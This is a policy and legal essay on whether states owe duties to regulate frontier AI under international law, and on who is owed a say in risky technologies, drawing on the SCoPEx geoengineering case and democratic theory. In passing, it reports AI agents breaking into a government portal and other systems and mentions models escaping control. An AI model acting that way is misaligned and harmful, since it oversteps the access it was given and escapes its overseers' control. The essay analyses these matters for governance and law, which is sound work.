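Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They start from the precautionary principle, which New Zealand invoked against French nuclear tests in 1995. The principle began in environmental law, but treaties and courts have since applied it to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. Druzin and his co-authors conclude that it now covers any grave but uncertain danger to human life, including AI.

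It is doubtful that the principle binds states outside the treaties that contain it. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had settled the question, and in 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only "a trend" towards making the principle customary law. Some scholars also confine it to the environment. Druzin and colleagues report these doubts and concede that the most demanding version, which would make developers prove their products safe, lacks enough international support.

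Even if the precautionary principle is binding, its usual form only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. The US government could still say that it regulates lightly because of the cost or competition with China.

John McGinnis, an American law professor, objects that AI's benefits are certain while its existential dangers are speculative, so governments should wait until they know more. Druzin and his co-authors reply that even Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety against a possible catastrophe whose probability nobody can estimate. This is a good answer on policy, but it does not create a legal duty for the United States.

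Precaution helps Australia more as part of due diligence. In the 2011 ruling, the chamber held that states sponsoring private companies to mine the deep seabed must act on "plausible indications of potential risks", even when the evidence is incomplete. A state that hosts AI developers is in a similar position, although the ruling rested on a treaty about the seabed.

Governments can also use precaution to justify their own restrictions. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges held that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. Australia could use this reasoning to defend a ban on a foreign AI model against a trade complaint, though the ban would not keep out a virus or an escaped system.

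### Whether the right to life reaches abroad

The second part of Druzin's argument relies on the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States ratified in 1992. Human rights treaties bind governments, not companies, but governments must protect people from dangers that companies create. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to a rubbish tip and a reservoir near people's homes. It expects states to license and supervise dangerous activities and to make operators take practical safety measures.

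The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, says states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life. A state can breach this duty even if nobody dies. Druzin and colleagues also cite the committee's 2022 decision on a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, in which the committee considered dangers from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. This shows that a threat need not be immediate, but the committee's majority found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islands. The United States could likewise argue that it still has time to protect people from AI that nobody has built yet.

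Courts also disagree about whether a state owes this duty to people in other countries. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in 2017 that a state can be responsible for environmental harm to people abroad if it controls the activity that causes the harm. The European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view in 2024, when it rejected claims by six young people from Portugal against more than 30 other countries over their emissions. It did so partly because accepting the claims would have extended each state's duties to people almost anywhere in the world.

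The Human Rights Committee is closer to the Inter-American view. It says the right to life protects people abroad if an activity affects their lives in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. The United States has long maintained that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects only people on its own territory. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, so a claim against China would have to rely on the right to life as customary law.

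In September 2026, UN human rights chief Volker Türk urged countries and frontier developers in a letter to act on AI's "unprecedented risks" (CNA, *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI*, 2026). The letter adds political pressure but can't settle whom the right to life protects. Australia has a better argument under the duty of due diligence, which has always concerned harm to other states.

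### Before anyone is hurt

The United States could argue that the complaint about catastrophe is premature. In its 2007 ruling on Bosnia's suit against Serbia over the Srebrenica massacre, the International Court of Justice held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place, although the duty to act begins as soon as the state learns of a serious risk. If the same rule applied to AI, the United States could not breach its duty to prevent a disaster until one happened.

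Australia would answer that the International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) treated the failure to take proper care as a wrong in itself. It could also point to the pulp mills case, where Uruguay broke its duties to notify and negotiate even though the mill had done no proven harm. Australia's best argument is therefore the procedural one that the US government let companies train and release dangerous models without requiring them to assess the risk to people abroad, and did not notify other governments.

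Australia could make a similar complaint about the portal, because it heard about the break-in so late. Under the Corfu Channel judgment, a state must warn others of a danger it knows about. But Australia would have to show that the US government knew, and OpenAI may not have told the government. The European Union requires frontier developers to report serious incidents to its AI Office. OpenAI has not said whether it reported the Australian break-in to the office, and it did not report another incident in May, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*.

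Unlike the complaint about catastrophe, the portal complaint concerns harm that has already happened, but that harm may be too small. If the agent only read some files, the United States could say that the damage was not significant.

### What counts as enough care

There is no agreed standard of care for frontier AI. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a CSIS comparison that runs to June 2026, finds that countries and US states disagree on key definitions and on who their rules should cover. Most of the US state bills that became law were modest and mirror what companies already do. A court that used such laws as its standard would therefore find that most of the industry had taken enough care.

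Europe's AI rules would help an Australian claim less than Australia might hope. Haggard and McKinney (2026) report in *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* that the European Union has postponed its main duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Its rules for general-purpose models remain in force. A June 2026 US executive order on the security of frontier models relies on voluntary measures. Australia itself shelved a plan for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI in December 2025, and American lawyers would cite that decision against its claim.

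But a court could find a breach without settling every detail. Due diligence depends largely on what a government knew and what it could do. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that the US government has applied export controls to one of Anthropic's frontier models, and doubts that the official review of models before release is as voluntary as it sounds. A government that can control who abroad receives a model would struggle to argue that it could not require safety tests.

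The United States would also struggle to claim it didn't know about the danger. EJIL: Talk! lists several incidents from 2026 besides the portal. OpenAI agents took over a German website in the spring and compromised Hugging Face, a software tools company, in July. By September, Anthropic had reported four cybersecurity incidents involving an early version of Claude. The heads of AI companies have also publicly warned of the dangers. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, see these warnings as a reason for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh is a former chief lawyer of the US State Department. In court, the warnings would serve as evidence that the US government had plausible indications of risk.

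Just Security raises the objection that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, while AI agents may act unpredictably. But foreseeability doesn't require predicting which website an agent will attack, and after several break-ins, another is foreseeable. This argument helps Australia less with the portal itself, because most of the break-ins came to light after June.

China could argue that it supervises AI more closely than the United States does, since it requires security assessments for many public chatbots. Much of that supervision concerns political content, though, and closer supervision would also make it harder for China to deny that it knew about a dangerous model or could have stopped it.

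A court would be far more willing to fault a government for requiring no risk assessment than for accepting a 1% risk where 0.1% would have been right. Due diligence requires a government to look for dangers and respond reasonably, but it sets no maximum risk. Australia could win a claim over the lack of a required risk assessment and still face most of the danger it had complained about.

### Causation and standing

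To receive compensation, Australia would also have to prove that the failure of care had caused it damage. In the Srebrenica case, the court awarded Bosnia no money because nobody could show that the massacre would have been averted if Serbia had tried to prevent it. Although there is no doubt about whose agent it was, Australia would have to show that proper American supervision would have kept it out of the portal.

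Causation would be much harder to prove after an AI-assisted pandemic. Investigators would have to find the attacker, work out which model they had used, and show that the attack would have failed without it. If the model's weights were public, the attacker could have run it on a private computer, leaving the developer with no record. The court might accept indirect evidence, as it did in the Corfu Channel case, if any survived.

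Standing, the right to bring a particular complaint, should be the easiest step. Australia was the direct victim of the break-in. The risk of catastrophe threatens every country, so it doesn't injure Australia specially, but under the 2025 climate opinion any state can complain of a breach of duties owed to all. The judges might extend this to AI, although almost every country has joined a climate treaty and no comparable treaty covers frontier AI. A state without special injury can ask for the breach to stop and for assurances that it won't happen again, which is mainly what Australia would want.

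### Finding a court that can hear the case

In 2014 the Marshall Islands tried to sue all nine nuclear-armed states over a catastrophic risk, accusing them of failing to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction, and the other six, including the United States and China, did not agree to take part. In 2016 the court dismissed the three remaining cases because the Marshall Islands had not shown that a legal dispute existed when it filed them. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. A state such as Australia could avoid this mistake by sending a formal protest before filing, but neither the United States nor China accepts the court's general jurisdiction today.

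A treaty clause could also give the court jurisdiction. Japan and the United States have a 1953 treaty of friendship and commerce that sends disputes about the treaty to the court. But it mainly protects Japanese people and businesses in the United States, so it would not cover a cyberattack on a hospital in Tokyo. Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, does accept the court's general jurisdiction but excludes disputes with Commonwealth countries, including Australia and Malawi.

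Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to find a tribunal for a claim based on precaution, and suggest using human rights bodies instead. The United States does not let individuals complain about it to the UN Human Rights Committee, but it does let other governments complain if they accept the same procedure, as Australia does. Governments have almost never used this procedure, and it leads to conciliation rather than a binding judgment.

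An injured government may also decide not to sue. After Chernobyl, several European countries considered claims against the Soviet Union, but none brought one. Some compensated their own farmers instead. Australia depends on the United States for its defence, and Malawi could not easily afford years of litigation against either host state.

### What a judgment could achieve

According to United Nations University's *Cases of Practice*, a state that breaches the duties in the climate opinion may have to end the breach, guarantee that it won't happen again, and make full reparation, including compensation. For AI, the first two matter most, because no court could compensate anyone after human extinction.

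A claimant would therefore need an interim order, like the one Australia obtained against French nuclear tests in 1973. Such orders are binding, but a court grants them only if there is a plausible basis for jurisdiction and a real risk of irreparable harm before the final judgment. Judges might accept that extinction is irreparable but doubt that it is likely within the next few years.

If the United States or China ignored a judgment, Australia could go to the UN Security Council, where both have a veto. In 1986, the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance with a judgment Nicaragua had won against it. An injured state may also take countermeasures, which means suspending some of its obligations to the wrongdoer to make it comply. Australia might have some leverage here, but Malawi would probably hurt itself more than it hurt the United States.

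### Asking for an advisory opinion

An advisory opinion would not require American or Chinese consent, but a single government cannot request one, as the German law blog Verfassungsblog points out. The General Assembly is the most promising of the UN bodies that can request one, because every country has one vote there and none has a veto.

No UN body has requested a legal opinion on AI. According to the Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026), a group of experts called in March 2026 for a special session of the General Assembly on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Such a session could put a question to the court, but in their published appeal the experts asked for international governance, not a legal opinion.

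International Intrigue's *UN brings climate change to the world court* reports that the climate request had about 130 sponsors and passed without a vote. The United States and China neither sponsored nor opposed it. They might well oppose a question about their own AI companies, but the request could still pass. In 1994 the General Assembly voted 78 to 43 to request an opinion on nuclear weapons, although the United States and several other nuclear powers voted against it. A separate request from the World Health Organization failed because the judges thought the legality of nuclear weapons lay outside the organization's work. A UN agency's request about AI might fail for the same reason.

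The court took almost 28 months to answer the climate question. If the length of task that AI agents can handle kept doubling every seven months, it would grow 16-fold in that time. A question about AI would therefore have to concern lasting duties, such as assessing risks and warning other states, rather than the abilities of particular models.

Asking the court for an advisory opinion is also risky, because if the judges said that no rule yet limits the risk a state may impose through AI, the host states would cite them for years. But a careful question about assessment and notification would probably get a useful answer, since the court has already recognised both duties in other cases. Seeking that answer would be a better use of a small country's influence than a lawsuit that the United States or China could block by withholding consent.

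### National courts and liability schemes

Australia could also sue OpenAI in an American court without the US government's consent. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) warns that essential gaps remain in liability for AI agents, especially for the companies that develop the models. Australia would have to show that OpenAI had been careless and that the break-in had cost Australia money. A claim about future catastrophe would be much harder, because US federal courts generally hear claims about future harm only if the harm is "certainly impending" or there is a substantial risk of it.

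Suing the US government would be even harder. American law bars most damages claims against it for injuries suffered abroad, and foreign courts usually treat it as immune. The Marshall Islands also sued in an American court and lost its appeal in 2017.

Victims can sue a foreign developer in their own country, but they may have to enforce the judgment abroad. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. He did not sue, but even this small dispute raised questions about which country's courts should hear the case and which country's laws should apply.

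The European Union has made such claims easier. Its revised product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A judge may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it too hard for the victim to prove one. But the rules do not cover a model that escaped before anyone put it on the European market.

Tran compares schemes for other dangers that cross borders and sorts them by how complex the harm is and how quickly people must respond. Insurers can handle harms with identifiable victims and measurable losses, but they struggle with sudden failures that spread through many systems and with slow damage to things everyone shares. Tools that might also work for AI include strict liability, which makes an operator pay even if it was not careless, and rules that direct all claims to one company so that victims don't have to work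 out who in a supply chain was at fault. Tran doubts that rival states will agree on a binding system.

Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage it does on the ground, even if the state took every precaution. The rule also covers launches by private companies, and both the United States and China have joined the treaty. In 1978, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about C$6 million under the treaty and other rules, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay C$3 million. Under a similar treaty for AI, a claimant such as Australia would not have to argue about what counts as enough care, but it would still have to prove that a particular model had caused the damage.

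## Who is owed a say: the cancelled Swedish balloon test and the all-affected principle

In 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Sámi people of the far north of Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, objected to a balloon flight that Harvard researchers had planned over northern Sweden, and the flight never took place. The council was claiming a say over a technology that had done no damage, whereas courts and liability treaties deal mostly with damage and who should pay for it.

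### A flight that would have released nothing

The flight was part of SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, led by Frank Keutsch and David Keith. They were studying solar geoengineering, or cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The best-studied method is to spray fine particles into the stratosphere, much as a large volcanic eruption does. Scientists do not know enough about how the particles would affect the ozone layer or regional weather, and most of their evidence comes from computer models.

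The Harvard team wanted to improve those models with measurements. According to the Keutsch Group, a balloon would rise to about 20 kilometres and release between 100 grams and two kilograms of material, probably calcium carbonate, an ingredient of toothpaste. The particles would spread through a column of air about a kilometre long, and the balloon would turn back to measure them. If the team used sulphates instead, it would release less than an airliner does in a minute.

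The Swedish flight, planned for June 2021, would not have released even that. It would have tested the balloon's steering, power and communications after launching from the Esrange space centre near Kiruna. Operators around the world flew more than 300 stratospheric balloons in 2019, and this one would have been about as dangerous to people on the ground as any of them.

Esrange is in Sápmi, the Sámi homeland. On 24 February 2021 the Saami Council and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to the project's advisory committee. Their letter, *Regarding SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation* (Saami Council, 2021), argues that the flight's purpose was to make a later release of particles possible, so nobody should judge it separately from the technology. It does not argue that the balloon would hurt anyone. Large-scale use of the technology could disrupt weather and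 food supplies for billions of people. The world might have to keep spraying for centuries, because temperatures would jump if it stopped. The hope of a quick fix could also weaken governments' will to cut emissions.

The signatories also objected to how Harvard was making the decision. The team had reached an agreement with the Swedish Space Corporation, the state-owned company that runs Esrange, without consulting the Sámi. Harvard had appointed the advisory committee itself, and almost all its members were American citizens or residents. The team had argued that no single research project should have to settle whether solar geoengineering is ethical or who should decide on its use, since projects in other fields don't have to settle such questions. The signatories replied that other fields don't carry the same risks. They wanted no further development of solar geoengineering without "full,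 global consensus on its acceptability".

In March the committee advised the team to suspend the flight until it had consulted the Swedish public, including Indigenous people. The team agreed. The Swedish Space Corporation called the flight off, although it still thought the project "fits well" with its mission, according to The Harvard Crimson. In June the council asked Harvard to end the project altogether, in a letter that 35 Indigenous groups signed.

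The project never flew. According to Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*, Harvard's notice of the decision, the team told the committee in August 2023 that it had suspended work, and Keutsch dropped the experiment in March 2024. The UN Scientific Advisory Board (2025) attributes the cancellation to strong public pressure, while Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* quotes Keutsch as saying it was time to pursue other research. The protests clearly stopped the Swedish flight, but it is less clear that they ended the whole project, and nobody with authority over it ever ruled that it had to end.

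### A claim over where research leads

The council had two grounds for its claim. The local ground was the Sámi's right to free, prior and informed consent, which campaigners quoted in Geoengineering Monitor's *Widespread opposition to solar geoengineering halts test flight* said the project violated. Under the UN's non-binding 2007 declaration on Indigenous rights, states should seek that consent before they approve projects affecting Indigenous land. The second ground was the danger of the technology itself, which gave the Sámi the same claim as everyone else on Earth. Moving the launch to Arizona would have answered only the local complaint.

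In *On the Role of Solar Geoengineering in Combatting Climate Change*, Risse (2023), a philosopher at Harvard, thinks the university should have done something like that. He wanted Harvard to take the council seriously, express its disagreement respectfully, and find another site. He supports the research because the world may need to limit warming quickly, and he accepts that its supporters must help ensure that nobody uses it as an excuse to avoid cutting emissions.

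A claim to a say over a technology's direction deserves more weight when fewer decisions remain between the present step and the danger. After the Swedish flight, deployment would still have required flights with particles, larger trials, a fleet of aircraft and at least one government willing to pay for it. Opponents could have intervened at each step, so the case for stopping a harmless balloon was fairly weak. Frontier AI offers fewer chances to intervene. A company can train a model, use it internally and release it within months, and thieves could steal the weights before the public knows the model exists. The council's argument is therefore stronger for a large training run than it was for the balloon.

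A later case in Mexico shows a weakness in relying on protest. In 2022 a startup called Make Sunsets launched balloons filled with sulphur dioxide there. The Mexican government said it would ban geoengineering, and the company halted its operations in the country. The company had already flown its balloons without setting up a committee, whereas Harvard had set one up and never released any material. If only people who ask permission have to stop, others will do the work without asking.

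### What touches all

The council's global complaint relies on the all-affected principle, the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects is owed a say in it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to a maxim in the emperor Justinian's law code, that what touches all must be approved by all. Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, gave it its modern form in 1970. He thought it was probably the best general rule for deciding whom a democracy should include, but he saw that each decision in a city would need a different set of voters, and that people who paid more tax might demand more votes. A Latin American friend had also told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections.

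A people cannot decide by vote who belongs to it, because somebody must first decide who may vote. Frederick Whelan named this difficulty "the boundary problem" in 1983. He objected that the all-affected principle does not avoid it. Whether a decision affects someone looks like a question of fact, but people disagree about such facts, so someone would have to rule on who was affected before each vote.

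In 2007, the political philosopher Robert Goodin worked out what the all-affected principle implies if applied consistently. Suppose a government must either let a company release an AI model or make it wait. Release exposes a farmer in Malawi to a risk, while delay harms a patient who needs a drug that the model would help to discover. If only the people affected by the actual decision may vote, nobody can tell who may vote until the decision is made. The sensible answer is to include everyone whom any possible outcome could affect, which here means both the farmer and the patient. But any hour or dollar could go to some other use, so almost anyone could be affected by almost anything. Goodin accepted that the principle would therefore give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world", as *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015)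 quotes him.

Goodin knew that giving all of humanity a vote was impractical and suggested coming as close to it as possible. Lagerspetz replies that people turned to the principle to decide where to draw boundaries, and Goodin's version removes them all. It also doesn't follow that when all of humanity can't vote, the next largest group should.

Including too many people can also be unfair. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects 1,000 people, with a million unaffected people also voting. Goodin answers that people with nothing at stake will vote at random and cancel one another out. Even if they did, the million would typically split unevenly by about 1,000 votes, and they would defeat a unanimous affected group about one time in six. Lagerspetz makes the more important point that people voting on matters that don't concern them follow their prejudices rather than voting at random.

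The objection to giving unaffected people a vote does not apply to a risk of human extinction, because everyone is affected. It would still apply to a world vote on how chatbots should answer Malawian schoolchildren. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, later argued that even in an ideal world where everyone could vote, there should be limits on what they vote about. On that view, a world vote could decide how much risk of an AI catastrophe is acceptable and leave most other questions about AI to individual countries.

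### Those who must obey

The main rival to the all-affected principle gives a vote only to people who are subject to a decision-maker's authority. Lagerspetz illustrates it with Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that if women could go to the scaffold, they should be able to enter the legislature. On this view, a government owes a share in making its laws to the people it can tax and imprison under them, but owes no vote to people abroad who are only affected by its decisions.

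The two principles differ over who has a claim to a say when the US government allows a company to publish a powerful model's weights. The Malawian farmer is affected, since an attacker could use the model to start a pandemic, but no American law requires her to do anything. She therefore has a claim only under the all-affected principle. The owner of a data centre in Malaysia is in nearly the opposite position. American export controls can require a licence for the advanced chips he uses to supply computing power to Chinese companies. Because he is subject to those controls, he could claim a say over them even if they cost him very little.

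Restricting the vote to people under a government's authority has an advantage. If everyone on Earth voted on American AI law, Americans would have about 4% of the votes on how to govern their own companies. But it seems strange to give someone a vote because of an export licence and not because of a risk of death. *Who Should Decide?* (Valentini, 2024) includes this objection to the rule, among others. Coercion matters because it limits what people can do with their lives, and other effects can limit them just as severely. *Enfranchising all subjected* (Goodin and Arrhenius, 2024) suggests treating subjection to authority as one way of being affected.

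Loss of control would also remove much of the difference between the principles. If an AI system, or a government that owned one, came to dominate the world, everyone would be subject to an authority they had never chosen. A right to vote granted then would be worthless. So even someone who thinks a vote is owed only to those subject to an authority has a reason to give people a say before such a system exists.

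Valentini, a political philosopher, rejects both principles as general rules. In an example she takes from Robert Nozick, a woman's choice of husband affects the suitors she turns down, but they don't get a vote. Valentini thinks decision-makers should usually consider the interests of the people they affect, but that whether those people should also vote depends on the setting and on what is feasible. As an Italian living in Britain, she felt more wronged by her exclusion from the Brexit referendum than from the 2016 US election, though she thought the American result would affect her more. Britain could easily have let long-term European residents vote, while a worldwide vote for the American president was impossible.

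By this reasoning, people in Malawi have little claim to vote in American elections. They may have a much better claim to representation in a separate body that deals only with catastrophic risk, because states could create one. Fung and Gray describe a modest use of the all-affected principle as a tripwire that alerts people when a decision seriously harms someone who has no influence over it. Frontier AI plainly sets off that tripwire, whichever theory one prefers for deciding how to respond.

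### Four kinds of say

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that carries a small risk of catastrophe, and the farmer objects. A say could mean any of the following:

- **A veto.** Her objection stops the release.
- **A vote.** She helps to decide, but a majority can overrule her.
- **Consultation.** The developer must hear her and respond, and then makes its own decision.
- **Justification.** Nobody has to ask her, but the developer must have reasons that she could not reasonably reject.

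The Saami Council demanded full global consensus, which was close to a veto, while Harvard's committee recommended consultation. In 1973 Australia claimed that French fallout needed its consent, which would have given a veto to a state. Most disputes about consent to AI become clearer once people say whether they want consultation, global consensus or a state veto.

#### Hansson's dilemma

Informed consent in medicine lets a patient refuse an operation after learning its risks. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that this model does not work when a project affects many people, because if each of them had a veto, the project would almost never go ahead. If only one person in a million refused an AI release, 8,000 people would still have refused it. But Hansson thought that a rule overriding such refusals "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" and so should not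 be called informed consent.

A veto on action is also unfair to people who would suffer from inaction. A patient waiting for a drug can't veto the delay, and people in a dangerously hot country can't veto a refusal to study ways of cooling it. If both sides had a veto, neither a release nor a ban would be possible. People a delay would harm have as good a claim to a say as people a release would endanger, which is a strong argument for some form of voting.

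In a 2016 paper, Pak-Hang Wong compared different models of consent for geoengineering. Nobody could opt out of a cooled planet the way a patient can leave a drug trial. Häggström considers geoengineering perhaps the closest parallel to superhuman AI in the literature, because both could affect almost everyone. AI is the harder case in one respect, because governments could not recall a model whose weights were already public. They could stop spraying particles, though temperatures would then rise quickly.

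#### Reasons no one could reject

Contractualism, which the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed in 1998, replaces actual consent with justification. An act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject the principles that would permit it. Each person's complaint counts on its own, so small gains for millions of people cannot add up to outweigh one person's terrible loss.

Contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risk. Some, such as Johann Frick, judge a risk by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. A 0.1% chance of extinction shortens the expected life of a Malawian with 50 years left to live by about 18 days. If AI also had a 10% chance of giving her an extra year, that would add about 36 days, and it would be hard for her to reject the gamble. If AI offered her nothing, she could reasonably object to others risking her life for their own benefit. On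 this view, the risk would be permissible partly because the gains were shared.

Other contractualists look at the people who are actually harmed. If a million people each run a separate one-in-a-thousand risk of death, about 1,000 of them will die, and each will have a complaint that far outweighs anyone's small gain. This view protects the unlucky, but it seems to forbid ordinary air travel, since aircraft occasionally kill people on the ground. It also gives oddly little reason to object to a small risk of extinction, where the most likely result is that nobody dies.

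Both versions have trouble with scale. A one-in-a-thousand risk of death gives the farmer the same complaint whether she faces it alone or with eight billion others, but most people would think the second case far worse. Justifying a risk to people without asking them is also easy to abuse. Ronald Dworkin pointed out that a hypothetical contract is not a contract, and a developer that applied the test to itself would be judging its own case. An independent regulator could make better use of the test by requiring a developer to show what the worst-placed people stand to gain.

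#### Häggström's taxi

Häggström compares his taxi driver, who asks a family whether to jump a rising bridge, with Sam Altman deciding in 2025 whether to release GPT-5. He finds three important differences. The driver knows the odds, while nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. The stakes are four lives in the taxi and eight billion in the AI case, though AI's possible benefits are also much larger than the five minutes the jump would save. The driver also asks his passengers, whereas Altman had asked few or none of the people he might put at risk. Häggström concludes that Altman had an even stronger duty than the driver to hold back.

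The comparison works well against a developer that asks nobody, but it helps less in deciding what to do once people have been asked, because eight billion passengers, unlike a family of three, can't all agree. Some of them would be on their way to hospital and might want the driver to jump. Häggström accepts Hansson's dilemma and doesn't require each person's informed consent. He argues that AI companies need democratically legitimate collective consent, partly because even safe, successful AI would disrupt jobs and transform society. That would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and in 2025 he saw neither condition met.

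But elections are national, and an American vote to accept the risk would not count as consent from Malawians. Häggström wants strict regulation in the United States first and binding international agreements soon afterwards, which would bring in other countries only at the second stage. A bare majority also seems too low a bar for an irreversible risk. People accept losing a vote partly because they may win a later one, and extinction would remove that chance. Requiring two-thirds or more of the vote would respect the minority better without giving each person a veto.

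### Users, autocracies and the unborn

The billion or so people who use AI have agreed to terms of service, but that doesn't mean they have accepted AI's risks, as a company might claim. Few of them know what the risk of catastrophe is, and closing their accounts would not reduce their exposure to it. David Hume made a similar objection in 1748 to the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He wrote that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep does not consent to the captain's rule by declining to jump into the sea. Widespread use does show that people value the products, which is relevant to how much risk is worth taking, but it is not evidence of what the roughly seven billion people who don't use them think.

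People who live under unelected governments present a different problem, because their rulers may not represent their views. V-Dem, a Swedish research institute, counted 72% of the world's population as living in autocracies in 2024. Leaving them out would punish them for having no vote at home, and would exclude most of the people exposed. International law already lets their governments speak for them. This is a poor substitute for consent, but even an autocrat usually wants his country to survive. Surveys and assemblies can reach some of these people directly, though their answers may not be honest in a country that punishes dissent.

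Future people can't vote, so Lagerspetz argues that the all-affected principle doesn't cover them. Someone can speak for their interests, but he doesn't count this as participation because they can't choose or dismiss that person. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö argues that we cannot even affect people who live several generations from now. A common argument for such a view is that different policies lead to different people being born, so nobody is worse off than they would otherwise have been. This is a reason not to assign votes to the unborn, but a bad reason to ignore the loss if there are no future generations. The people who decide can care about that loss without holding that it wrongs anyone in particular.

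The present generation is tempted to favour itself, and future people can't object. Risse thinks the best available remedy, though a partial one, is to listen to Indigenous groups, whose traditions often take a very long view of the land. This would bring in a perspective that AI companies mostly lack. But Indigenous people also have interests in the present, and they may disagree among themselves about AI as much as anyone else does. Wales took a more bureaucratic approach in a 2015 law that created a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review and make recommendations on public bodies' decisions but can't block them.

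### Counting states, people or a sample

In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has one vote, the same as India. The 97 smallest members form a majority but contain less than a tenth of the world's people. Small states can still use such forums effectively. Sulyok (2025) reports in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?* that Switzerland proposed further work on solar geoengineering research at the UN Environment Assembly in February 2024 and withdrew the proposal after African countries objected. Those governments had much more formal influence there than the Sámi had at Harvard.

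Counting people instead of states would give India and China about 35% of the votes. The European Union combines the two methods, and many of its laws need the support of 55% of member states containing 65% of its population. Under the same rule worldwide, approval of a level of AI risk would need 107 states with more than five billion people. No single country could block it, though India and China together would come close. The United States, with 4% of the world's population, would lose most of the control it has now and would have little reason to agree. The outcome would also depend heavily on whether the vote was needed to permit a risk or to forbid it, because a deadlock would leave the risk forbidden in the first case and permitted in the second.

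A citizens' assembly avoids relying on governments. Its organisers choose ordinary people by lottery, give them time and expert evidence, and ask for recommendations. In 2021 the Global Assembly did this for climate change with 100 people from around the world. An assembly of that size, drawn in proportion to population, would have about four Americans and a one-in-four chance of including anyone from Malawi. With 1,000 members it would have two or three Malawians. Assemblies can show what people think once they have studied a question, which an election campaign rarely does. But the people who aren't chosen haven't authorised anyone to consent for them, so an assembly is better suited to advising governments than to replacing them.

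Surveys reach many more people but ask much less of them. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. Americans were among the most concerned, at 50%. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* cites similar American polls to argue that voters would probably end the whole enterprise if given the choice. The polls don't support that, because a person can worry about AI in daily life and still want to keep using it. Pew also didn't ask what chance of catastrophe people would accept. Some proposals for an international limit on AI would require public agreement before going ahead, and they would need much better evidence of it than these polls provide.

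In 2016 Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. Truthdig points out that this never happened. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot by proposing and voting on rules for its behavior, but it did not ask them whether to build more powerful models or how much risk to take.

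## The 2026 call by national leaders for control of frontier AI

On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders asked for an international check on the most capable AI models, which no developer had offered in its experiments with public participation. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, led the appeal. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text, which is about a page long and makes three requests:

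1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
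3. UN members should build on existing bodies and "explore creating" an international institution. It would set standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

AFP, in The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), described the safety measures as binding, but the word "binding" does not appear in the call. "Mandatory" appears only in the request to companies, and a company can't make testing mandatory for its rivals. The leaders do not ask governments to pass a law. They also ask for tests before deployment, not before training, so a developer could comply and still use a dangerous model internally for months.

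The third request is the most ambitious and the least specific. The leaders do not say who would set the thresholds, who would report that a model had crossed one, or what the states could then do. They also do not ask the developer to stop while the states meet, whereas under the International Law Commission's articles a government has to wait up to six months for its neighbours' response before it approves a dangerous project.

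A capability threshold is also different from a limit on risk. It describes what a model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a virus, but the risk also depends on the model's safeguards, who can use it and how well the company guards its weights. Two governments could agree on the threshold while one accepted a 0.01% chance of catastrophe and the other 1%. The call doesn't specify a tolerable level of risk. In 1973 France asked Australia what legal limit on fallout it had in mind, and if the US government asked the signatories a similar question about AI, they would have no agreed answer. They had reason to leave out a number, since estimates of the risk vary enormously and any figure would probably have put off some signatories. Agreeing on a limit was also slow for climate change, where governments adopted the 2°C goal 18 years after the 1992 convention.

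### Twenty countries or 22

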